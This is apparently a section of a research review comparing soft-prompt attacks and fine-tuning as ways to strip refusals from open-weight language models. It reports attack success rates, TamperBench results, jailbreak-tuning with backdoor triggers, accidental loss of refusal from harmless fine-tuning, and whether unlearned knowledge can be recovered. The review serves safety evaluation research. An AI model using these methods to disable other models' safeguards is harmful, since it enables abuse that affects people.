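Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) tested six models in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, including two from 2025, Phi-4-mini and SmolLM3. They used per-request soft prompts on 100 harmful requests, and counted a request as a success if any of 20 responses was harmful. A language model judged the responses, and the researchers read every response it marked as harmful.

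| Model | Success without a soft prompt | Success with a soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13% | 95% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% |
| GLM-4 9B | 56% | 88% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 70% |
| Average | 48% | 81% |

The averages understate the effect on models that normally refuse. The first three models in the table rose from an average of 12% to 76%. SmolLM3 and Mistral already answered almost everything, so there was little refusal to undo. Mistral scored lower with a soft prompt, perhaps because the vectors made some of its answers garbled or irrelevant, and the researchers put such answers in a separate category from harmful ones.

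The 58% for Llama 3.1 8B is well below the 100% that Schwinn and colleagues reported for per-request prompts. The two studies used different models, requests and judges, and Dubey and colleagues used soft prompts only as a baseline for their own attack, so they may have put less effort into training them. But Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found the effect "comparatively mild" at seven to eight billion weights in *TamperBench*, whose 21 models include the Qwen3 family from 2025. None of these studies tried soft prompts on the largest open-weight models of 2026.

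### Returning a chat model to its pretrained behaviour

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, trained soft prompts on ordinary text instead of harmful requests. Turning a pretrained model into a chat assistant makes it slightly worse at predicting general text. Nordby tried to reverse this in the chat version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, by training soft prompts to improve its predictions on a large general collection of English text. Nordby used this as a stand-in for removing refusals, to test whether an input alone could undo fine-tuning.

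Nordby measured the average loss per token on text kept out of training. The chat model's loss was 2.334 without a prompt and 2.294 with a 64-vector soft prompt. The pretrained model's loss was 2.310 without a prompt and 2.285 with its own 64-vector prompt. It is fairer to compare the prompted chat model with the prompted pretrained model than with the unprompted one, because a soft prompt can also help a model adapt to a new collection of text. The gap between the two models was 0.025 without prompts and 0.009 with them, so by this measure the soft prompt removed nearly two-thirds of the difference that chat training had made.

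The difference was small to begin with. A loss of 2.334 means the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 9.7%. The soft prompt raised this to 10.1%, compared with 10.2% for the prompted pretrained model. Four vectors were enough to improve the predictions somewhat, but a single vector made them slightly worse.

Nordby trained the prompt on about 15.4 million tokens of text, while the 130 requests in the Llama 2 test, together with their openings, probably came to a few thousand. Ordinary text contains few conversations, so it gives the training program little information about how an assistant behaves. Nordby did not look for the smallest amount of text that would work, so the experiment does not show how much was necessary.

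The chat model with a soft prompt also kept some of its chat habits. Nordby asked the models how to tell someone you forgot their birthday. The original chat model offered advice. With a soft prompt, it ignored the question and wrote a new conversation in which a user wants project ideas for high-school students and an assistant suggests an art exhibition and a park clean-up. The pretrained model with a soft prompt wrote a help page about setting up an online shop. Nordby attributes the remaining habits to the shortage of formatted dialogues in the training text, which meant that training did little to suppress them.

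Nordby found the soft-prompted chat model "far more willing to engage in questionable behavior" while still responding as an assistant. This fits the idea that a soft prompt can weaken refusal without removing the rest of the chat training. But the evidence is sample outputs from one small model, and Nordby measured prediction loss, not an attack success rate.

A control experiment supports the view that the prompts drew on abilities the model already had. Nordby also trained soft prompts for Pythia, a family of small pretrained models, on its pretraining dataset. These prompts gave no improvement; the 410-million-weight model's loss was 2.64 without a prompt and 2.66 with 64 vectors. If vectors could easily supply general skill at predicting text, they should have helped here too.

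### Conditional distance

Nordby's broader aim was to measure how close a model is to a particular behaviour by counting the vectors needed to produce it. The conditional distance is

C(M, D, T) = min { n : L(M, D, n) ≤ T },

where L(M, D, n) is the loss of model M on data D with a trained soft prompt of n vectors, and T is the highest loss that counts as success. If one vector is enough, the behaviour is readily available. If no number is enough, it may be impossible to reach through the input alone. When a task has no obvious threshold, Nordby looks for saturation instead, the point at which another vector no longer improves the loss by a meaningful amount.

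Two tasks show the contrast: repeating a fixed string over and over, and predicting the moves in recorded chess games. The table gives the losses for a Pythia model with 410 million weights on repetition and one with 160 million weights on chess.

| Vectors | Repeat a one-token string | Repeat a nine-token string | Predict chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 15.46 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.158 | 2.82 | 1.66 |
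| 4 | 0.0003 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.557 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.0023 | 1.01 |
| 1,024 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.910 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the conditional distance is between two and four vectors for the one-token string and between 17 and 64 for the nine-token string. Nordby did not test the lengths in between. The chess loss was still falling slightly at 1,024 vectors, and the model still struggled to produce legal moves. Nordby suggests that the model had no significant hidden ability at chess, and that the vectors combined unrelated abilities to imitate surface features such as the format of the moves.

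The chess figures also need some care because a small trained network generated the vectors from the players' ratings. Training could therefore adjust more parameters than the number of vectors suggests.

On this scale, answering a refused request seems close to a safety-tuned model's normal behaviour, because a single vector gave Llama 2 a final success rate of 89.7% on new requests. The comparison is loose, since Nordby's definition uses a loss and the Llama 2 figure is a success rate from keyword matching.

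The count also depends on how well the training works. With 16 vectors, the 410-million-weight model had a loss of 1.40 on a five-token string but only 0.557 on a nine-token one, which Nordby attributes to unstable training. In a path-finding task, the same model did worse with 64 vectors than with 16, probably because the longer prompt needed more training than it got. In a table of results, this undertraining looks the same as overfitting. A measured conditional distance is therefore best read as an upper limit, because better training might find a shorter prompt that works.

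### Knowledge released or supplied

A soft prompt's vectors can carry information of their own, so a short conditional distance does not prove that the model already had the knowledge in its answer. The clearest evidence on this comes from models trained to forget something.

In the Harry Potter test described earlier, a soft prompt brought the score of an "unlearned" Llama 2 close to that of the original model. Schwinn and colleagues had checked that the training openings did not give away the answers. Without a soft prompt, the model said Hagrid's giant spider was called Sprinkles. With one, it rambled before giving the right name, Aragog.

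The universal prompts did better than the per-request ones. With one, five and 20 vectors, universal prompts reached 30.9%, 30.9% and 25.5%, while per-request prompts reached 25.5%, 21.8% and 20.0%. If the prompts were supplying the answers, training a separate prompt for each question should have done better. The researchers think sharing one prompt across all questions, or using fewer vectors, limits overfitting.

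They also trained a universal prompt on a quarter of the questions, and it got 12 of the other 42 right (28.6%). This is stronger evidence of released knowledge, because neither those questions nor their answers were used to train the prompt. The numbers are small, though, and a prompt trained on half of the questions got only 5 of the other 28 right. The scoring was also generous, since it allowed repeated attempts and counted answers read from the model's intermediate layers. The model's normal output alone gave 10 correct answers out of 42.

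Repeated attempts matter because sampling the unlearned model 100 times per question without a soft prompt did nearly as well. In the first version of the study, 3.6% of those samples were correct on average, compared with 9.7% of the prompted responses in which the model agreed to answer. The soft prompt therefore seemed to make correct answers more likely, beyond giving the model more chances to guess. Using both methods together raised the cumulative score to 38.2%, higher than the original model scored in one attempt.

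The second test used TOFU, a dataset of questions about invented authors. Schwinn and colleagues trained Llama 2 on it and then used two methods to make the model forget part of the dataset. They scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The unlearned models scored 0.28 and 0.26 without a soft prompt, and between 0.49 and 0.54 with one. Universal prompts trained on a quarter of the questions scored up to 0.52 on the rest. Part of the increase may have come from the model restating the question in a full sentence, which would share words with the reference answer even if the facts were wrong.

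In a third test, the researchers trained a universal prompt on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book, so that Llama 3 8B would predict the second sentence from the first. On 100 new pairs, the ROUGE-1 score rose from 0.11 to 0.22. They interpret this as extracting training data, but the prompt could have picked up the book's style and character names from the 527 pairs. Either would increase the overlap with unseen sentences, even if the model had not memorised them.

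Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, argue that soft prompts are too powerful to test whether a model has forgotten something. They trained a separate prompt for each question, using the answer itself as the training target. If training failed, they doubled the number of vectors, up to 16. A model that had forgotten the answers should have needed more vectors than one that remembered them.

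On TOFU, Llama 2 needed an average of 3.07 soft-prompt vectors to produce the answers if it had never seen the dataset, 2.95 after training on it, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after any of seven forgetting methods. None of the differences was statistically significant. TOFU's questions are about fictional writers, so a model that had never seen the dataset could not have known the details in the answers, and the soft prompts must have supplied them.

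Chen and colleagues trained vectors to make a model output strings of characters chosen at random, with no question in the input. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400, although some training runs failed and had to start again.

The string's 150 characters each came from a set of 94, so together they contain about 980 bits of information. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for more than 65,000 bits, which makes the result less surprising. An ordinary token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 can convey at most 15 bits, so a text prompt would need at least 66 tokens to specify the same string. Conditional distance also depends heavily on the model and the training, since one vector was not enough for Nordby's small model to repeat a string of nine tokens.

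Chen and colleagues show convincingly that getting a known answer from a model does not prove that the model remembered it. They do not show that the forgetting methods worked, and they note that simple rewording has defeated most of them. Their measure, the number of vectors needed to produce an answer, was also rather imprecise. It varied widely from question to question, and with longer training every answer needed only one or two vectors, so a difference would be hard to detect.

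Chen and colleagues trained on the answers, while Schwinn and colleagues left them out of the Harry Potter and TOFU training targets. Showing that vectors can store an answer therefore does not explain how a prompt could produce one it was never trained on.

### A control for supplied knowledge

A better test would combine the strengths of both studies. It would run the same procedure on a model that never had the information, and keep the answers out of training. Suppose researchers invent 100 authors and train one copy of a model on facts about them, then train that copy to hide those facts. A second copy is never trained on the facts. The researchers train a universal soft prompt for each copy on 25 questions, using openings that do not contain the answers, and test each prompt on the other 75.

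If the first copy goes from 5 correct answers to 40 while the second stays at 5, the prompt has released knowledge that was in the weights. If both copies reach 40, the gain must have another cause, such as clues in the questions or a scoring method that rewards guesses. Both copies need the same number of attempts, because extra guesses could otherwise look like recovered knowledge.

Chen and colleagues' objection is much weaker against a universal soft prompt tested on unseen requests, because its vectors hold no information about any new request. In the Llama 2 test, the training targets also contained only agreement to answer. If the model gave detailed, accurate information on an unseen subject, most of that information must have come from its weights or from the request itself.

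A universal prompt can still supply something more general, such as a tone, a format or a tendency to agree. It may also benefit from similarities between the training and test requests. The 520 requests in the first version of the study appear quite repetitive. Of the 12 on which the soft prompts most often failed with Mistral, 11 were about illegal drugs. A random split will probably put close variants of the same request in both the training and test sets, so success on the test set may overstate how well a prompt would work on an entirely new subject.

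The largest remaining gap in the evidence is whether the answers are accurate. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether training a model to agree makes it invent more false information. Neither a judge model's approval nor low perplexity would show whether it does. For example, when the researchers asked the unlearned Harry Potter model for the name of the three-headed dog, it wrote several sentences with emoji in place of a name before it gave the correct one, Fluffy. The researchers counted this as a success because they already knew which word to look for.

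## How fine-tuning removes refusal

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the model answers requests it used to refuse without anything added to the input, whereas a soft prompt works only while it is in the input. A few dozen examples can be enough to remove refusal, and developers sometimes remove it by accident when they train a model on harmless data.

### What changes when the weights are trained

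Suppose again that someone wants a model to answer English questions in French. They collect K questions X with French answers Y, as they would for a soft prompt, but they minimise the loss over the model's weights θ:

minimise (1/K) Σₖ −log Pr(Yₖ | Xₖ; θ) over θ.

Fine-tuning computes updates in the same way but applies them to the model's weights instead of a soft prompt. Afterwards, the model and every copy of it answer every question in French. The change takes up no room in the input and draws no attention away from the user's question.

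Fine-tuning can also remove refusal well beyond the training examples. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmful requests and answers in French, then tested them on harmful requests in English. The models scored 0.76 on average on the StrongREJECT scale, close to the 0.82 they scored after the same kind of training in English.

Fine-tuning can also teach new skills, such as the reverse sorting that Petrov and colleagues could not teach with a prefix. Fine-tuning on harmful material may therefore remove a model's refusals and add to its knowledge in the same run. When the training set is large, it is hard to tell where the detail in an answer came from. But 64 examples can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of unrelated questions, so with a set that small, most of the detail must come from pretraining.

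### How few examples it takes

Research in 2023 showed that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues warned in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that safeguards at the time covered the use of a finished model but not further training by customers. Hossain and colleagues list that paper among several that suppressed refusals with only a few harmful examples. Also in 2023, Lermen and colleagues applied LoRA to the chat versions of Llama 2, including the one with 70 billion parameters. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues report in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that the resulting models refused about 1% of unsafe instructions, while the originals had refused all of them.

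Fraser and colleagues also cite one study that removed safeguards with 100 malicious examples and another that removed GPT-4's with 340. OpenAI has never released GPT-4's weights, so the GPT-4 training had to go through the company's fine-tuning service.

Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can still remove refusal from newer models. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on either 64 or 3,000 harmful examples, trying 70 combinations of settings for each. The best StrongREJECT scores were around 0.63 with 64 examples and 0.7 with 3,000, so 47 times as much data added about 0.07. This difference is more informative than either score alone because scores depend on the grader. The researchers use two graders elsewhere in the study, and the lighter one tends to give lower scores. It gave a similar model an average of 0.76 after malicious attacks, while the main one gave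 0.85.

### TamperBench's results

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because the studies use different models, training settings and judges. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to evaluate many attacks with the same procedure. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. These included pretrained models, assistants and five hardened models.

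Of the nine attacks, six train the model on harmful examples, two train it on harmless text, and one is a soft prompt. Each fine-tuning attack used 1,350 examples. For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of training settings. The researchers discarded any trial that cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value. They reported the highest StrongREJECT score among the rest.

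This cap is needed because training can make a model much less capable while removing its refusals. Without the cap, the version of Qwen3 8B that appeared most harmful scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from the original model's 59%. The cap kept the score from falling below about 53%.

The table gives the average score across the 21 models. Three of the attacks are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on requests that contain wording meant to get around refusals.

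| Attack | What is distinctive about it | Average StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | The wording sets helpfulness against caution | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains every weight | 0.82 |
| LoRA | Trains small added matrices | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Links compliance to a fixed trigger | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | Uses French translations | 0.76 |
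| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | Links compliance to a described style | 0.76 |

Every model, hardened or not, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

These scores are closer to upper limits than to typical results, because each is the best of up to 40 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate how well the chosen settings would do on new requests. The averages also don't measure how much the attacks raised the scores. Mistral 7B's assistant version already scored 0.64 before any attack, so it had less refusal to lose.

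A low score can also reflect poor answers rather than refusals. The pretrained Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights averaged 0.76 under the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the eight-billion-weight version, mostly because the smaller model gave worse answers. The two refused about equally often (12% and 10%).

Larger models seem no harder to attack. With LoRA and only 64 examples, Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their eight-billion-weight counterparts. These experiments cover only two models and the researchers call them preliminary, but the results suggest that the main effect of a model's larger size is better answers once it stops refusing.

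### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training on harmless data also weakened refusals, though less than training on harmful data did. TamperBench shows the same pattern. The assistant version of Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured a much larger effect from very little data. They trained two models on 100 or 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers that contains no harmful requests or refusals. They then used a language model to judge the models' responses to a set of harmful requests. The table also gives scores on MMLU, which is related to MMLU-Pro but easier, with four options per question.

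| Harmless training | Llama 3.1 8B: unsafe responses | Llama 3.1 8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5 7B: unsafe responses | Qwen2.5 7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| Full, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| Full, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

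Full fine-tuning on 100 examples cut Llama's MMLU score by a fifth, and fine-tuning on 5,000 left it barely better than guessing. A developer would probably notice that much damage and discard the model. The Qwen result is more worrying, because that model lost only 6% of its MMLU score while its rate of unsafe responses rose almost ninefold. A developer could easily mistake this for successful, ordinary fine-tuning.

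Extra safety tuning beforehand did not prevent the loss of refusal. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on another 256 refusal examples, which reduced its unsafe responses to 0%. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmless examples then raised them to 85.7%. When they used about 10,000 refusal examples instead, 59.6% of responses were unsafe after the same fine-tuning.

LoRA did far less damage with 100 examples, but its protection weakened as the data grew. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found that LoRA training on school maths problems substantially reduced safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than harmful training did. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the examples responsible for the loss of safety often look benign, which makes screening difficult.

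How much refusal a model loses in fine-tuning depends partly on chance. Fraser and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on two harmless datasets, repeating each run five times with a different random seed, the number that fixes details such as the order of the examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially every time. But in the most extreme case, models that differed only in the seed and the randomness in generating responses complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests. Researchers who train one model with a new safeguard and one without could mistake a difference of that size for a benefit of the safeguard.

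The same researchers kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own. Training on these reduced safety much less. With one dataset, safety improved slightly at first, then ended a little below where it started. The training method was the same in both cases, so most of the loss of safety seems to come from training the model to produce text it would not have written.

### Why a small update is enough

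Whether a model refuses or answers depends on a few possible openings with similar scores, so a modest change in those scores can reverse the outcome. Guo and colleagues measured this with a margin, the score of the strongest refusal token minus the score of the strongest compliance token at the start of the response. Suppose a model gives "Sorry" a score of 6 and "Sure" a score of 4. The margin is 2, and if these were the only two options, the model would refuse about 88% of the time. If training raises "Sure" to 7, the margin falls to −1 and the model refuses about 27% of the time, even though "Sorry" still scores 6.

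Guo and colleagues found that after Llama was fine-tuned on 100 harmless examples, its refusal score still rose through the middle and later layers, but its compliance score rose earlier and went higher. They conclude that the training disrupts the link between recognising harm and refusing, but leaves the recognition mostly intact. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* found the same after harmful fine-tuning.

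The claim that fine-tuning disrupts refusal in the last layers rests on mixed evidence. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. But after the final layer, the model does little more than convert activations into token scores, so this copy would restore most of the margin wherever the damage had occurred.

The ease of restoring refusal is better evidence that the underlying ability survives. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought unsafe responses back to 0%; after 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. In the model with the most safety tuning, starting the response with an apology cut the unsafe response rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without further training. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports full recovery from a single safety example in five models, even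 after harmful fine-tuning. These results make it less surprising that a few examples can also remove refusal.

Another explanation looks at the weights. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, approximate the damage that a small change Δθ does to a safety behaviour as

damage ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the behaviour is to movement in each direction. A step of length 0.1 along a direction with sensitivity 200 does damage of 1, while the same step along a direction with sensitivity 2 does damage of 0.01. Safety seems to depend on relatively few directions. In Guo and colleagues' measurements, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total over the 64 largest for refusals, and 27% for science questions.

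If only ten directions out of eight billion affected refusal, a random training step would put about one part in 800 million of its squared length into them. Springer and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning can move the model much further in these directions. Even if the first steps avoid them, the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the path towards them. They prove that, when this happens, movement into the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to the square of training time t. Damage depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least in proportion to t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies it by at least about 16.

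The proof covers only the early part of training and assumes that the starting model is already optimal at every safety behaviour. The LoRA results fit the general pattern it predicts, with little damage after 100 examples and much more after 5,000, but two data points are too few to confirm fourth-power growth.

Guo and colleagues' work on data selection supports the idea that a safe first step in fine-tuning guarantees little. They picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. In the model with 256 extra refusal examples, training on these raised the rate of unsafe responses to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples, so careful selection reduced the damage but did not prevent most of it.

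They also found that sensitivity in part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals after harmless training, but only 1.2-fold for science questions. They treat this rise as the source of the fragility, but it may be a symptom. A model that is nearly certain to refuse produces almost no gradient on a refusal, so its measured sensitivity starts low and would rise if the model became less certain for any reason.

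The wording of refusals also affects how well they survive fine-tuning. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* compared training a model to give a fixed refusal with training it to give an arbitrary fixed sentence. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps, and both produced gradients more than seven times as large as those from answers that discussed the particular request. Training on a stock refusal is therefore much like training on a memorised string. Refusals that explained what was wrong with each request lasted better, but they still weakened substantially. After further training on 10,000 harmless examples, the rate of harmful responses rose from 35.1% to 60.6% in a Llama 3 8B model trained to give explanations, and from 41.9% to 79.8% in a version trained on stock refusals.

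### Reinforcement learning and supervised training

All the fine-tuning described so far is supervised, meaning the model learns to reproduce answers someone has supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers of its own, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. Training usually also penalizes large changes from the original model.

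Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, compared the two on the same harmful requests with similar computing resources. They ran supervised training with three step sizes because larger steps change the weights more. The first figure in each table cell is the share of responses to StrongREJECT's requests that a classifier judged unsafe, and the second is the score on GSM8K, a test of school maths.

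| Model | Before | Supervised, smallest steps | Supervised, largest steps | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 9% / 81% | 33% / 75% | 65% / 40% | 73% / 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6% / 89% | 30% / 88% | 68% / 49% | 79% / 89% |
| Ministral 8B | 20% / 73% | 69% / 74% | 71% / 43% | 84% / 75% |

For the Qwen models, supervised training either left many refusals in place or badly damaged the model's maths. Reinforcement learning removed more refusals with almost no loss in performance. The contrast is weaker for Ministral, because supervised training with the smallest steps already made 69% of its responses unsafe, with no loss on GSM8K and relative losses of 5% on a second maths test and 9% on MMLU-Pro.

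The comparison may also exaggerate the gap. TamperBench searched over 40 combinations of settings and found supervised attacks that kept nearly all of a model's MMLU-Pro score, so testing only three step sizes probably does not show supervised training at its best. Still, reinforcement learning had the highest rate of unsafe responses on all three models without any such search.

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own writing. Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers did little damage to its safety, and the same may hold for its other abilities. Consistent with this, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that supervised training on reasoning written by a different model could reduce capability. The explanation is not settled, however, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*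 (2026) describes the effects of both methods on existing abilities as incompletely understood.

The same tendency to preserve what a model already does can protect refusals when the training is harmless. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems whose answers a program can check. In their analysis, training multiplies the probability of each way of answering by exp(g/β), where g is its success rate and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model uses two methods equally often for a sum, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%. With β = 0.4, training raises the better method's share from 50% to about 73%. If success is unrelated to safety, this reweighting leaves average safety unchanged.

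On five sets of unsafe requests, they found that models trained this way kept or improved their safety while getting better at reasoning. The comparison with supervised training is less controlled, because their two supervised models came from other groups and differed in training data as well as method.

Reinforcement learning can reduce safety when success and safety are connected. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) trained a model to handle requests for medication refills. Supervised training first taught it to ask more questions, which raised its score on high-risk cases from 0.151 to 0.195 but wasted time on simple ones. Reinforcement learning then cut the number of questions. The overall score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, but the score on high-risk cases fell to 0.032, well below the untrained model's. The study measured careful checking rather than refusal,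 but a reward that favours quick or compliant answers could weaken refusal in the same way.

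## Soft prompts and fine-tuning compared on cost, strength and reach

Two studies have compared the methods directly, and their results conflict. In 2024, Schwinn and colleagues found that a universal soft prompt removed Llama 2's refusals slightly more often than fine-tuning did, and used less memory. In 2026, Hossain and colleagues found that soft prompts had a comparatively mild effect on models with seven or eight billion weights, and that each run cost seven to eight times as much as fine-tuning. Differences in how the teams set up their tests could explain much of the conflict, but neither team ran the experiment that would settle it.

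### The two comparisons

Schwinn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 examples from a collection of conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers out of AI models. They used QLoRA, a version of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen weights less precisely. In the first version of the study, fine-tuning had a success rate of 88.8% on 390 test requests. A universal soft prompt trained on 130 other requests matched this after 30 training iterations and reached 93.6% after 90.

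In the version published at NeurIPS, Schwinn and colleagues report 91.6% for the soft prompt after 20 iterations and 88.8% for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning figure stayed the same, perhaps by coincidence, even though the requests and the method of judging changed.

The soft prompt's lead is small, about 19 of the 390 requests in the first version, and it depends on when training stops. By the final check, the one- and five-vector prompts roughly tied with fine-tuning, while the 20-vector prompt did 22 points worse.

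Hossain and colleagues used a soft prompt of 20 vectors in TamperBench, where the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had average StrongREJECT scores of 0.76 to 0.84. One form of jailbreak-tuning had the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, so the soft prompt was the strongest attack on at most seven. They call the soft prompt's effect mild based on how much it raised the score, but the score had less room to rise on models that already answered many requests, such as Mistral 7B.

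The two comparisons differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Schwinn and colleagues | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 2 7B | 21 models with up to 8 billion weights |
| Type of soft prompt | Universal | Almost certainly per-request |
| Soft-prompt settings | Chosen after trying several training methods | One fixed set |
| Fine-tuning settings | One set | Best of 40 |
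| Fine-tuning examples | 100 | 1,350 |
| Scoring | Success or failure | Grade from 0 to 1 |

### Why the results might differ

Hossain and colleagues took their soft-prompt method from *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024), which trained a separate prompt for each request. TamperBench almost certainly did the same, although Hossain and colleagues do not say so. This helps explain why the method needed so much compute, but not why its effect was mild, since a prompt should work better when it is trained and tested on the same request. Schwinn and colleagues reported 100% success with such prompts on every model they tried.

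However, that 100% came from allowing 20 chances per request. Schwinn and Geisler measured the effect of the extra chances on hardened versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. An earlier evaluation had found success rates of 15.7% and 9.6%. They raised these to 57.2% and 51.7% by changing the vectors' starting values and how training updated them. Checking 20 responses per request, taken at different points in training, raised both rates to 100%.

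The first version of the Llama 2 study shows a similar gap. Per-request prompts with 20 vectors succeeded on 68.5% of requests when the researchers judged only the first response that gave the agreeing opening, and on 100% when they counted every check.

Hossain and colleagues list the training settings they copied but do not mention the repeated responses. If they graded only one response per request, that could explain much of the mild result. This explanation is inferred, but it is a strong candidate because repeated responses had a large effect in Schwinn and Geisler's tests.

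Hossain and colleagues report that they searched for the best fine-tuning settings on each model but used one fixed combination of soft-prompt settings on all 21. Schwinn and Geisler had chosen that combination without a systematic search. In their own tests, two changes to the method raised the success rate by more than 40 points on each model, so a search might have made TamperBench's soft prompts considerably stronger, although nobody has measured by how much.

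The 2024 comparison had the opposite imbalance, and again the method that received less tuning did worse. Schwinn and colleagues tried several ways of training soft prompts but report only one fine-tuning setup. They also trained and tested the soft prompts on requests from the same collection, but fine-tuned the model on unrelated conversations.

The 93.6% success rate came from matching refusal phrases, which can greatly overstate success, but the published version still found 91.6% with a judge model, so the scoring method explains little of the high rate. A yes-or-no judgement does differ from a StrongREJECT grade, which also measures how specific and convincing the responses are. After harmful fine-tuning in TamperBench, the assistant version of Llama 3 8B refused 10% of requests, and its responses averaged 4.82 out of 5 for specificity and 4.75 for convincingness. Rescaled to run from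 0 to 1, these ratings average 0.946, and multiplying by the 90% of requests it did not refuse gives 0.85, which matches the model's reported average.

If a soft prompt produced answers of the same quality to only 57% of requests, it would score 0.54. If it produced answers to 92% of requests but the answers earned only half marks, it would score 0.46. Both scores would look low next to 0.85, even though a judge might count the second result as a 92% success rate.

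Newer models may also be harder to attack with soft prompts. Dubey and colleagues reached a success rate of only 58% on Llama 3.1 8B, even with 20 responses per request. But Schwinn and colleagues reported 100% on Llama 3 70B, so a model's age and size cannot be the whole explanation. Some recent models can reason at length before they answer. *Fool's Gold* (2026) notes that switching this mode on or off measurably changes the results of attacks, and that researchers rarely state which mode they used when testing tampering.

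A fair test would train a universal prompt, per-request prompts and a LoRA on the same model, using the same requests. Each method would get the same budget for tuning, and the same grader would judge one response per new request. For now, the two studies support only the conclusion that soft prompts can match a lightly tuned fine-tuning attack on an older model but have not matched a well-tuned one on newer models.

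### Size and training cost

A soft prompt of 20 vectors for Llama 2 7B contains 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 trained numbers. A small LoRA that adapts two matrices per layer at rank 8 has about 4.2 million (32 layers × 2 matrices × 8 × 8,192), or 51 times as many. The whole model has about 7 billion, roughly 85,000 times as many as the soft prompt. At two bytes per number, the soft prompt takes up 164 kilobytes, the LoRA 8.4 megabytes and the full model 14 gigabytes.

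These sizes matter for storing and sharing the results, but much less for the memory needed in training. Even at 16 bytes of working data per trained number, the total is 1.3 megabytes for the soft prompt and 67 megabytes for the LoRA. Both are negligible beside the model's weights, which either method has to load.

Schwinn and colleagues write that the soft prompt needed "significantly less memory (25%)", which could mean either a quarter of the memory or a quarter less. The saving probably came from the activations that the program stores to compute gradients, since the number of trained values cannot explain it. Activations take up more memory when the training texts are longer or the program handles more of them at once, and the fine-tuning data consisted of whole conversations instead of short requests.

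The claim that soft prompts needed fewer iterations is also hard to interpret. In the first version, the researchers suggest that training on fewer requests meant fewer updates, which implies that one iteration covered the whole training set. If so, soft prompt training processed 3,900 examples in 30 iterations over 130 requests. Fine-tuning made 50 updates and processed between 500 and 2,000 examples, depending on how many of the researchers' four graphics cards it used. The soft prompt may therefore have needed to process more examples to reach the same success rate, although its examples were probably shorter.

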